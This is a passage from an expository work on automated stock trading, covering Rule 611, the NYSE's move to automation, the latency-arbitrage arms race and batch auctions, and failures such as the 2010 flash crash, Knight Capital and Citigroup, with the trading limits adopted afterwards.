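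Rule 611 of Regulation NMS replaced this arrangement with a stricter ban on trade-throughs, but it protected only automated quotes. To qualify, a market had to let an incoming order execute immediately at the displayed price, up to the full quantity shown. It also had to cancel any unfilled part of the order, report back to the sender, and update the price. Once the order arrived, the market could exercise "no human discretion in determining any action taken with respect to" it. The rule set no fixed time limit, but other markets could bypass a market that repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

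An exchange could still display a price that needed a person's approval, and an investor could choose to wait for it, but everyone else could now ignore that price when trading. Exchanges also no longer earned a share of market data revenue for these manual quotes, and automated markets could display prices that conflicted with them.

The SEC's first proposal, in February 2004, would have let fast markets ignore a slow market's price only when the difference was small, so manual markets would have kept some protection. At a hearing that April, other participants argued that manual quotes should get no protection, and nearly everyone who later commented on the point agreed. Many of the commenters were competing venues or large customers of the exchanges. The rule that ended protection for manual quotes was therefore partly a product of competition, though it took effect through the regulator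 rather than through customers moving their business.

The SEC also wanted a trade-through rule because about one trade in 40 was taking place at a worse price than the best one on display, and it doubted that the investors concerned knew. Brokers had their own reasons for choosing a market, and their customers could rarely check an individual trade. If customers do not notice a worse price, they may not notice a few seconds' delay either, so a slow exchange could keep their business for a long time despite competition from faster ones.

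The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two. According to Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026), the two dissenters, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, argued that it would restrict competition between markets and that the SEC should improve access to quotes instead. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) later relaxed the word "immediate" to allow a deliberate delay, but only one too short to impede fair access to the price, and so too short for a person to execute the trade.

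Atkins now chairs the SEC, and on 11 June 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 611. Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities opposed the repeal on the day comments closed, arguing that it could hurt small investors and public exchanges. The rule was still in force in late October. Gayed's investment newsletter piece *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects it to end in the first quarter of 2027. Repeal would remove the penalty on manual quotes, but brokers would no longer have to respect anyone's quotes and would be no more willing to wait 15 seconds.

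### The Hybrid Market

At the same hearing in April 2004, the NYSE and another exchange with a trading floor announced plans to execute orders automatically while keeping their floors. The NYSE already automatically executed orders of up to 1,099 shares with a specified price. Its new system, the Hybrid Market, extended automatic execution to much larger orders.

Dan Labovitz, who worked on the New York Stock Exchange's move to automated trading, recalls that management saw order numbers rising and concluded that expanding the floor would cost too much and that no clerk could type 20 strokes a second. Someone buying 100 shares at the advertised price gained nothing from an auction, and the exchange stopped insisting on one. The conversion took more than two years. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Hybrid Shrinks Turnaround Time* reports that the average time to complete an order fell from 14 seconds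 to 9 in the first phase.

Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, studied the introduction of the New York Stock Exchange's full Hybrid Market system at the end of 2006. The time to execute a market order (an order to trade at once at the best available price) fell from 10 seconds to less than one. Prices became more efficient because they contained less random noise, but adverse selection increased and widened spreads, so investors paid more to trade immediately.

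This differs from the study of automated quotes, in which spreads narrowed, perhaps because the two changes sped up different people's actions. In 2003 traders who posted offers got fresher information and could correct a stale price sooner. In 2006 traders who wanted to take those offers could do so in under a second, before the person or program that posted them had reacted. The specialist's ten-second delay had probably given some protection to anyone with an offer on the book. If so, whether removing a delay helps or harms other participants depends on whose actions it held back, which can't be learned from execution time alone.

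The NYSE also kept a way to return trading to human control. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, automatic execution in that stock switched off and the specialist took over. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, worried that exchanges would switch to manual trading whenever it suited their members. The SEC therefore required exchanges to define in advance when they would switch. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), a qualitative study of the NYSE from 2003 to 2012, argues that keeping the floor's network of people alongside the algorithms made the market more resilient, based on the market's behaviour in the crash of May 2010.

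### Where people stayed

People kept a larger role in big trades. An order for 100 shares fits inside the quantity already on display, so it needs no negotiation. But an order to sell half a million shares may have no ready buyer near the current price, and displaying it would push the price down, so someone has to look for buyers without revealing too much. Trades of at least 10,000 shares still made up almost a third of the NYSE's reported volume in 2004, according to figures that the fund manager Fidelity gave the SEC. By then algorithms were taking over some of this work by cutting large orders into small pieces and spreading them over the day.

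People also stayed in the auctions that open and close each day's trading. Each auction executes many orders together at a single price, at a time known in advance, so arriving a millisecond before a competitor matters much less. A floor broker can spend the last part of the afternoon finding out what other people want to trade.

The pandemic made it possible to test whether floor traders were still useful. The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020, continued trading electronically, and partly reopened the floor on 26 May. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) compared how spreads and pricing changed in the affected stocks and in a control group over the same period. This removes the effect of turbulence that hit both groups equally, but not of any that hit NYSE stocks harder. Without the floor, spreads were wider and prices strayed further from their efficient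 level.

The effect was modest, with pricing errors rising 2–6% according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. An error of 10 cents would have grown to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents. According to an earlier summary of the study, reproduced by Interactive Brokers, the effects were strongest in the opening and closing auctions. Roesch offers two explanations. People on the floor pass on information that electronic trading does not carry, and clients can give a broker some freedom in how to handle an order. Neither involves approving individual trades, which machines had been executing for over a decade.

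In a study released while its floor was shut, the NYSE claimed that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day. The exchange had an interest in that finding because its floor set it apart from its competitors. But Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020) reports that the NYSE had not lost significant market share from closing the floor. Customers apparently stayed for at least the first two months, even though the service got slightly worse. This suggests that people can add value without bringing in enough business to pay for themselves.

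### Competition or regulation?

This history supports the second premise of the argument from speed, that whoever skips approval gains by it. Peterffy chose to automate his orders, and electronic venues took business from dealers by executing trades without them. The compulsory system of 1988 is an exception, because it hurt dealers by taking away their ability to refuse trades.

According to the third premise, those who keep approval either lose business to those who skip it or start skipping it too. A comparison between NASDAQ and NYSE stocks supports this only in part. The old agreement against trade-throughs covered stocks listed on exchanges such as the NYSE. It did not cover NASDAQ stocks, so brokers could send orders for those straight to the fastest venue, and electronic venues won a large part of NASDAQ trading within a few years. The NYSE still had 79% of trading in its own stocks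 in January 2005, by the SEC's later count, even though its orders took about ten seconds. By October 2009, its orders took less than a second and its share was 25%.

The NYSE lost most of its share after it had become fast. If slowness alone had driven customers away, the loss should have come earlier. A better explanation is that the old agreement had sent orders to the floor, while under Rule 611 the NYSE's quotes had no priority over other automated quotes at the same price. Comparing the NYSE with NASDAQ does not isolate the effect of the rules, because traders also prefer a market where many others already trade, which would have protected the NYSE under any rule. NASDAQ's customers also had more reason to leave, because they resented its dealers' wide spreads.

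The NYSE would probably have automated small trades without Rule 611. Its clerks could not keep up, its customers saw no point in an auction for 100 shares, and it had automated its quotes two years before the rule existed. It announced the Hybrid Market more than a year before the SEC adopted the rule, but two months after the SEC first proposed one, so the announcement may have been a response to the SEC. The rule made the change more urgent and more complete, because after 2007 competitors could ignore an exchange's quote if a person had to confirm the trade.

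The earlier agreement had the opposite effect, keeping a human step in place for more than 25 years by making faster markets wait for it. This shows that competition does not always remove people from a process if a rule binds all the competitors. Investors also sometimes missed two prices while waiting for a person to respond about one of them.

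## Why trading firms kept racing after people were too slow

By the end of 2007, a person who had to confirm each trade could no longer compete on a large American exchange. Firms kept paying for more speed because they were now competing with other firms' machines. Much of this competition was over latency arbitrage, which is profiting from trades at out-of-date prices.

### One stale quote

A market maker is a firm that posts offers to buy and sell throughout the day and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker in New York offers to sell 100 shares of a fund at $100.01. The fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. The futures price jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.05.

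1. The news from Chicago reaches several firms' computers in New York at almost the same moment.
2. The market maker's software sends the exchange a message to cancel its offer.
3. Rival firms' software sends orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange puts the messages in order of arrival and handles them one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the offer disappears and the rivals' orders fail. If a rival's order comes first, the rival buys 100 shares for $4 less than they are worth, and the cancellation fails.

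Traders call it sniping when a rival trades at a market maker's outdated price before the market maker can cancel it. Traders usually profit from information that others lack, but a sniper can profit from information every firm has, because the exchange has to process one firm's message first. If the market maker and four rivals are equally fast, the cancellation is processed first only one time in five. Being as fast as its rivals therefore gives a market maker little protection, and it has to cover its losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which ordinary investors pay.

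In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim blamed this problem on the way exchanges handle orders. Exchanges serve orders one at a time, in order of arrival. The rule dates from the trading floor, where nobody could have noticed a difference of a few millionths of a second, but computers apply it even to differences that small.

### Why every firm buys speed

Suppose two equally fast firms compete for a prize of 100, and each wins half of it on average. Either can buy faster equipment for 20. If only one does, it wins the whole prize. The table gives the first firm's profit, then its rival's.

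| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| First firm stays slow | 50 and 50 | 0 and 80 |
| First firm buys speed | 80 and 0 | 30 and 30 |

The first firm earns more by buying speed whether the rival stays slow (80 against 50) or buys speed too (30 against 0). The rival faces the same choice, so both buy, and each earns 30 instead of the 50 it would have earned if neither had bought. Together they have spent 40, and each still wins half the races. A promise not to buy speed would be hard to rely on, because a firm that broke it while the other kept it would raise its profit from 50 to 80.

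With these rules, firms buy speed whenever it costs less than half the prize. The leftover profit also attracts newcomers. With five fast firms, each expects to win 20 and spends 20, so none of them makes a profit and a sixth would lose money. Together the five spend 100 on equipment, as much as the prize is worth. Cheaper technology doesn't reduce this total, because at a cost of 10 there is room for ten firms, and together they again spend 100.

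Trading firms keep spending on speed because equipment that is fast one year is slow a few years later. They have bought microwave links between cities, undersea cables, chips with the trading program built in, and rooftop space next to exchanges.

If the two firms managed to hold back, they would save 40, but investors would save nothing. The prize of 100 would still come from market makers whose offers were sniped, and they would pass the loss on to everyone who trades. Removing the prize requires changing how the exchange works.

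### A prize that did not shrink

Competition usually reduces an easy profit. Budish and colleagues checked whether this had happened with the pair of assets from the example, the futures in Chicago and the fund in New York. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the profitability of these opportunities stayed constant. Firms had to be faster to capture the same profit. A fast human trader needs half a second to react, so even in 2005 the median opportunity was too short for a person, and the race from then on was among machines.

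Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. Measuring latency arbitrage across a whole market required counting the races. Ordinary market records don't show them because they leave out the orders that came too late.

*Quantifying the High Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, uses 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages, obtained through a formal request by Britain's financial regulator. The messages cover the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They include the previously missing notices in which the exchange told a firm that its attempt to trade or cancel had failed.

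The 100 largest stocks each had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Half a second is at least 50,000 times as long. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first but lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

Races made up about 20% of trading volume, though the average race was worth only about £2. In about a fifth of races, the winner's trade showed a loss one second later.

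Six firms accounted for 82% of the race wins and 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the trading that took standing offers in races but had posted only 42% of the offers taken, so on balance they were sniping everyone else. One would expect this concentration if speed is expensive and only a few firms can recover its cost, although the study does not measure what the firms spent.

The worldwide figure of about $5 billion a year is much less certain than the London results. Race profits in London came to 0.0042% of the value traded, and Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill applied that rate to the 2018 trading volume reported by stock exchanges worldwide. This assumes that other markets lose the same share as London did during nine weeks in 2015. The share may differ because countries vary in how many exchanges trade the same stock, and each additional exchange is another place where a price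 can be out of date.

Some exchanges also include their opening and closing auctions in the volume they report, which makes the estimate too high. But the estimate also leaves out electronic trading away from exchanges, as well as futures, currencies and bonds. With stricter or looser definitions of a race, the total ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. All of these figures measure the money at stake in the races, and the firms keep less than that because they have to pay for the cables and the rooftops.

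### Who benefits from the speed

In the two-firm example, the first firm to buy speed raises its own profit by 30 and lowers its rival's by 50. Together the two firms lose 20, the cost of the equipment. Others seem unlikely to benefit enough from earlier price corrections to make up for this loss. It is hard to think of a company or a pension fund that would make a better decision because a share price was right ten microseconds earlier, especially when the market maker was about to correct it anyway.

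Defenders of fast trading can point to the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automated quotes in 2003, when spreads on the largest stocks narrowed, and Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill agree that replacing people with machines made trading cheaper overall. Most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when machines were replacing people and firms were not yet racing over microseconds. This timing fits the view that the first seconds saved were worth far more to investors than the later microseconds, but it is only suggestive, because other things changed in those years too, including the move to one-cent prices.

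Speed kept bringing some benefits after that. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) collects several measurements of the effective spread, which is what investors pay to trade immediately. The spread fell by 2% in Sweden when market makers could buy a better connection to the exchange, and by 10% in Japan after the exchange upgraded its system. But it also fell by 2.6% in the United States when rain or snow disrupted some firms' latency arbitrage. As with the two changes at the New York Stock Exchange, the effect on investors seems to depend on which traders get faster, and an exchange that sells faster connections to everyone speeds up both market makers and snipers.

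The London study's main estimate is that removing latency arbitrage would cut the cost of immediate trades by 17%. Under other definitions of a race, the estimate ranges from 7% to 42%. A fund that trades billions would notice the difference, but Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill acknowledge that a household saving for retirement would not.

### Two ways to remove the prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes all matching orders at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker's cancellation would have until the end of the interval to arrive. A rival that is ten microseconds faster would benefit from its speed only if the news came in the last ten microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval.

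If the cancellation still misses the deadline, several rivals will want the same 100 shares. Arriving first no longer gets them the shares, so they have to compete on price. Their bids push the auction price towards $100.05, and the market maker sells at about what the shares are worth.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) argues against batch auctions, though the firm is a market maker and so has a stake in the question. It objects that traders in a batch auction cannot see firm offers beforehand and learn only afterwards whether they have traded, which makes it harder to correct a wrong price or pass on a risk. It also points out that an exchange that ignores arrival times needs another way to share out scarce stock. If the exchange does so in proportion to order size, traders have a reason to ask for more than they want.

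An exchange can also keep continuous trading and add a short deliberate delay, known as a speed bump. IEX, an American exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. The delay protects traders who "peg" an order to the best price on other exchanges. IEX's own computers update pegged orders without the delay, so the pegged price has already moved by the time a sniper's order gets through. The delay doesn't help a market maker who must send a cancellation from outside, because the cancellation waits just as long as the sniper's order.

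Ordinary offers at a fixed price get no such protection. An exchange could protect them by delaying only the orders that try to take an offer and letting cancellations through at once. But market makers could then also withdraw offers while ordinary investors' orders were waiting, so those investors might not get the attractive price they saw on the screen. An American exchange must also keep the delay very short for Regulation NMS to protect its quotes.

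### Taiwan tries the reverse

In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. It had been the only large exchange using batch auctions throughout the trading day. If the theory is right, the switch should have increased sniping and made trading more expensive.

This was hard to test because the switch came on 23 March, early in the pandemic. Taiwan's main index fell by 3.7% that day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. Indriawan and colleagues therefore compared Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, where the pandemic took a similar course early on. They compared the two groups from November to January and again from May to July, which left out the most turbulent months.

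Relative to the Korean stocks, market makers' losses to adverse selection rose by 36%. The effective spread rose by only 5%, because the rest of the spread, which covers market makers' profits, equipment and the risk of holding shares, fell by 11%. Perhaps they could sell unwanted shares more easily when they did not have to wait for the next auction. Among the less heavily traded stocks, the two effects cancelled out, so trading cost about the same as before. Some measures of price accuracy improved and others got worse.

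Trading volume still went up. According to the abstract of a later version of the study, *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), the exchange lost some ordinary trading but gained more from latency arbitrage. Exchanges earn more when volume is higher, so they can profit from a design that costs their customers money. This may be one reason so few have adopted batch auctions. In 2021 the exchange operator Cboe got permission to hold them on one of its smaller American exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there too.

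Citadel Securities studied the same switch, using Hong Kong as the comparison, and concluded that continuous trading was better for investors. Its claim that spreads narrowed is weak. Auctions have no quoted spread, so it substituted the typical price movement over two minutes, which can fall for reasons unrelated to the cost of trading. Indriawan and colleagues used a much closer approximation, the gap between the best buying and selling prices left unfilled after each auction. Citadel Securities' figure of 15% more trading is also on the high side. Volume rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, so Taiwan's volume grew by about 8% relative to Hong Kong's.

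Its finding on the number of shares on offer is harder to dismiss. Across the five best prices on each side, the number more than doubled in Taiwan and hardly changed in Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues counted only the shares at the best price and found slightly fewer than before. Both results can be true. An investor with a small order may have paid a little more after the switch, while one with a large order found more shares at slightly worse prices.

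Taiwan's exchange had cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the cuts improved the market overall, so slower is not always better. The best interval may be between zero and five seconds, as Budish and colleagues propose, but Taiwan went straight from five-second auctions to continuous trading without trying one.

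### Still too fast for approval

None of these designs would bring back the person who confirms each trade, and their inventors did not intend them to. "We are not nostalgic for the era of human-based trading," Budish says in Newswise's *Two from Chicago Booth Win AQR Insight Award for Research*, and he expects algorithmic firms to remain essential under batch auctions. If auctions run every tenth of a second, each one ends before a fast human trader can react to news, and IEX's delay is more than a thousand times shorter than that trader's reaction time.

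With five seconds between auctions, a trader in Taipei who saw a headline could sometimes get an order into the next one, but there was hardly time for a second person to check whether the order was a mistake. A market maker that changed its offer in each of 300 stocks once per auction would need 60 approvals a second.

A rule that applies to every trader can therefore end the race between machines while leaving their advantage over people almost unchanged. If an exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, a firm that took two minutes to approve an order would miss 1,200 auctions. To give the firm's reviewer a fair chance, the exchange would have to hold auctions minutes or hours apart, like the ones that open and close the trading day.

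## Trading failures people could not stop in time, and the limits that followed

Faulty software can make thousands of bad trades in the time it takes someone on a trading floor to notice a colleague's single mistake. Exchanges, regulators and trading firms have responded mainly with limits that machines enforce. They introduced or tightened many of these limits after failures in which people either could not keep up with the software or, as at Citigroup in 2022, approved the mistake themselves.

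### The crash of 6 May 2010

The E-Mini is a Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500 index. On 6 May 2010 the market was already falling because of worries about Greece's debts, and by 2:30 p.m. the orders waiting to buy E-Minis were worth less than half as much as in the morning. Share prices then fell by another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the crash in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints its summary, which gives this sequence:

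- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund group starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software aims for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- 2:41 to 2:44: High-frequency trading firms that have bought some of these contracts start selling them. The price falls by about 3%.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but end up owning only about 200 more. The price falls by another 1.7%.
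- 2:45:28: Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon starts to rise.

The fund's software sold faster when volume rose, even if the extra volume did not come from new buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the software would sell about 900 in the next. If trading firms then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would sell 3,600. The fund finished selling in 20 minutes. Its one earlier sale of this size, which combined manual orders with software that took account of price and time, took more than five hours.

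*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed trading records, concludes that the high-frequency firms often blamed for the crash did not cause it, because they traded on 6 May in the same way as on the three previous days. This is compatible with the joint report's account, in which the fund's sale started the fall and the firms' usual behaviour made it faster.

The five-second pause was too short for human approval, but CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says it brought buyers back by letting traders enter, modify and cancel orders. The timing supports this, although prices might have turned then anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

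The pause applied only to the futures, and trading in individual shares got worse. Many market makers had software that stopped trading after a sharp price move so that people could decide whether to continue. Their staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm stood to lose, and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Some firms went back to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, and their traders could keep up with only some of the securities they usually covered.

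Orders to sell at any price then matched with placeholder bids as low as one cent, which market makers post only because they must always quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled all of them after the market closed.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The system ran on eight servers, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This program had a function that counted the shares already traded and stopped the program when an order was complete. Knight moved that function in 2005, and nobody tested the program after the change. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*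 (2013) describes what happened next.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers over several days, but a technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old program, and on the eighth server the signal still switched it on. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system started sending e-mails to a group of employees that named the old program in an error message. It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

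The eighth server handled 212 customer orders that morning and kept sending new orders to the exchanges for each one, because it could not detect when the customer's order was complete. Senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The server kept trading while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers began running the old program too.

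In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit on the account would have stopped the trading in the first second if Knight had connected it to the order system. The account also held positions from other sources, so a working limit might have needed to be higher, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading within about 40 seconds.

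Slow human reactions only partly explain the failure, though, because Knight had an hour and a half between the first e-mail and the opening of the market. The SEC also points out that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. The check would have added little time to an installation that already took days. Knight could easily have had someone approve the software, even though people could not have approved the millions of small orders it sent.

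### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A person did approve the orders in Citigroup's case, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe how. The two British regulators together fined the bank's London-based trading arm £61.6 million.

On a British bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. At 8:54 a.m. the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units to sell instead of as their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order was to sell $444 billion of shares.

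The trader then checked the size of the order in a box that multiplied the number of units by their price. The price feed was down, and the software had filled in a price of −1. The box therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were about hard limits, which no trader could override. Most were about soft limits, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. One soft-limit warning should have shown the value of the whole order, but because the price feed was down, it showed only that the value could not be found. A last window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The first orders reached the bank's trading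 software by 8:56:40, so the trader took at most 40 seconds to get through both windows.

| Check | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on individual shares | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
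| Cancellation by the trader | About $25 billion | $1.4 billion sold |

The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds and did not act on them. European share prices were falling by then, and the desk was calling colleagues and reading the news to find out why. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07, found the mistake, and after several attempts cancelled the order at 9:10:30. A second monitoring team sent an e-mail about the order at 9:31. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. A broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and the bank lost $48 million.

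Automatic limits stopped about 93% of the order, but the trader's two approvals stopped none of it, although the order was more than 7,000 times too large. The catch rate c in the break-even rule was therefore zero for a kind of error that a reviewer should find easily. The trader who approved the order had also made the mistake, the figure they relied on seemed to confirm it, and the most important warning was missing its number.

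There was also no need to hurry. The trader had chosen software that would spread the sale over the rest of the day, so a ten-minute check by a colleague would have done little harm. The slow sale limited the damage by leaving time to cancel most of the order.

A hard limit on the total value of the order would have blocked all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but Citigroup did not add one to the London system until 11 days after the incident.

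### Which limits bound, delay or reverse a trade

Several of the arrangements now in use let trades run at machine speed until something unusual happens.

| Arrangement | Effect | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Bound the size or price of orders | A check by the broker's software |
| Price bands | Bound the price, then delay trading for five minutes | A sharp move in one security |
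| Market-wide halts | Delay all share trading | A large fall in the S&P 500 |
| Kill functions | Cancel orders that have not yet traded | The firm's staff or software |
| Cancellation of erroneous trades | Reverses trades already made | A review by the exchange |

*Pre-trade limits* are limits authorised in advance. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a set amount of credit or capital. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight was already subject to the rule when it failed. Its $12 million penalty was the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

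Citigroup's case is good evidence that such limits can work, because the regulators published what each one stopped. It also shows how much their effect depends on where people set them. The hard limit on each share was $2 billion, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control originally suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5%. Staff raised that threshold to 15% when the pandemic made markets more volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident.

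People can also work around a limit without understanding why it stopped them. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a European exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order. The monitoring desk split the order in two and sent the first part. The desk did not know that the order was paired with an equally large sale for the same client, which the exchange had also rejected. Citigroup bought 2 million shares without selling any, and lost $2.7 million.

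*Price bands* combine a bound with a delay. For most of the day, a large company's shares may trade only within 5% of their average price over the last five minutes, and a smaller company's usually within 10%. If the average is $25, a large company's shares can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy at that price or withdraw the offer. If they do neither, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

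The limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee that runs the bands, counts 97,195 of these 15-second periods in 2025 and 10,763 five-minute pauses. About 89% of the periods therefore ended without a pause. People have little time to discuss anything in 15 seconds, so software probably resolved most of those, leaving the five-minute pauses for cases where human judgement might help.

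The bands do not stop a gradual fall. If a share lost 1% a minute, its five-minute average would fall too, and the price would stay within 5% of that average. After half an hour the share would be down 26% without triggering a pause. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) explains that the bands are designed for sudden moves like those of 6 May 2010, and that the pauses allow prices to change for good reasons.

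The evidence on whether the price bands work is moderately favourable. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, quickly reversed price moves were less frequent under the bands than when American markets had no limits for individual shares. Other things changed between those periods, so the bands may not explain the whole difference.

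It is less clear whether the bands improved on the simpler system they replaced. Under that system, introduced soon after the 2010 crash, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% within five minutes. Hughes and colleagues found some evidence that the bands worked better than these pauses. But Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found no fall in the number of trades that exchanges had to cancel, and more frequent pauses in smaller companies' shares.

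Some of the pauses were false alarms. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* examines a change in how exchanges choose a share's first reference price of the day when it does not trade in the opening auction. The frequency of pauses fell by more than 75% after the change.

The bands also apply only during the normal trading day. In May 2026 the committee was preparing a proposal for bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., because exchanges planned to start overnight trading in December. Fewer people are likely to be watching at those hours, so automatic limits will matter more.

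*Market-wide halts* stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. According to a rule filing published by the SEC, the halts are meant to slow extreme price moves when a severe fall may exhaust the supply of buyers. The market's fall on 6 May 2010 did not trigger any of the halts then in force, and regulators later lowered the thresholds.

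These halts give people time to think, but they are so rare that it is hard to tell how well they work. They can also backfire. China introduced halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016 and suspended them within days, after both thresholds were reached twice in the first week. A common explanation is that investors could see a halt coming and hurried to sell before trading stopped.

Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*, an emergency stop that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. It cannot reverse trades that have already happened. It puts a person on the loop, but only if that person realises that something is wrong and knows to use it. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. At Citigroup, three and a half minutes passed between the trader's first suspicion and the successful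 cancellation. At that morning's average rate, the bank would have sold another $350 million of shares in that time.

*Cancellation of erroneous trades* is an undo window, and it can lose money for people who trade in a crisis. In 2010 the exchanges chose the 60% threshold for cancelling trades only after the event. If a firm had bought a share at $10 that was worth $40 at 2:40, and quickly sold it for $30, the exchange would have cancelled the purchase, which was 75% away from the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 25% away. The firm would then have owed a share it did not have and had to buy one for $40, turning a $20 profit into a $10 loss.

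Several firms told the regulators that they feared being caught like this, which gave them a reason to stop buying when buyers were most needed. The SEC approved clearer standards that September. Clear standards do not help a firm whose mistaken trades are at ordinary prices, as many of Knight's were.

For errors of size and price, these limits are a good answer to the fourth premise of the argument from speed, that no alternative is as fast while keeping people in control. But that control depends on how well people set the limits, and both Knight and Citigroup had failed to connect or update limits they already knew how to build.

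### A market without a common halt

Crypto exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $1,000 might hold $10,000 of bitcoin, and a 10% fall would wipe out their stake. Before this happens, the exchange's software sells the bitcoin without asking anyone, so that the customer's losses do not fall on others. Each forced sale can push the price down further and trigger more.

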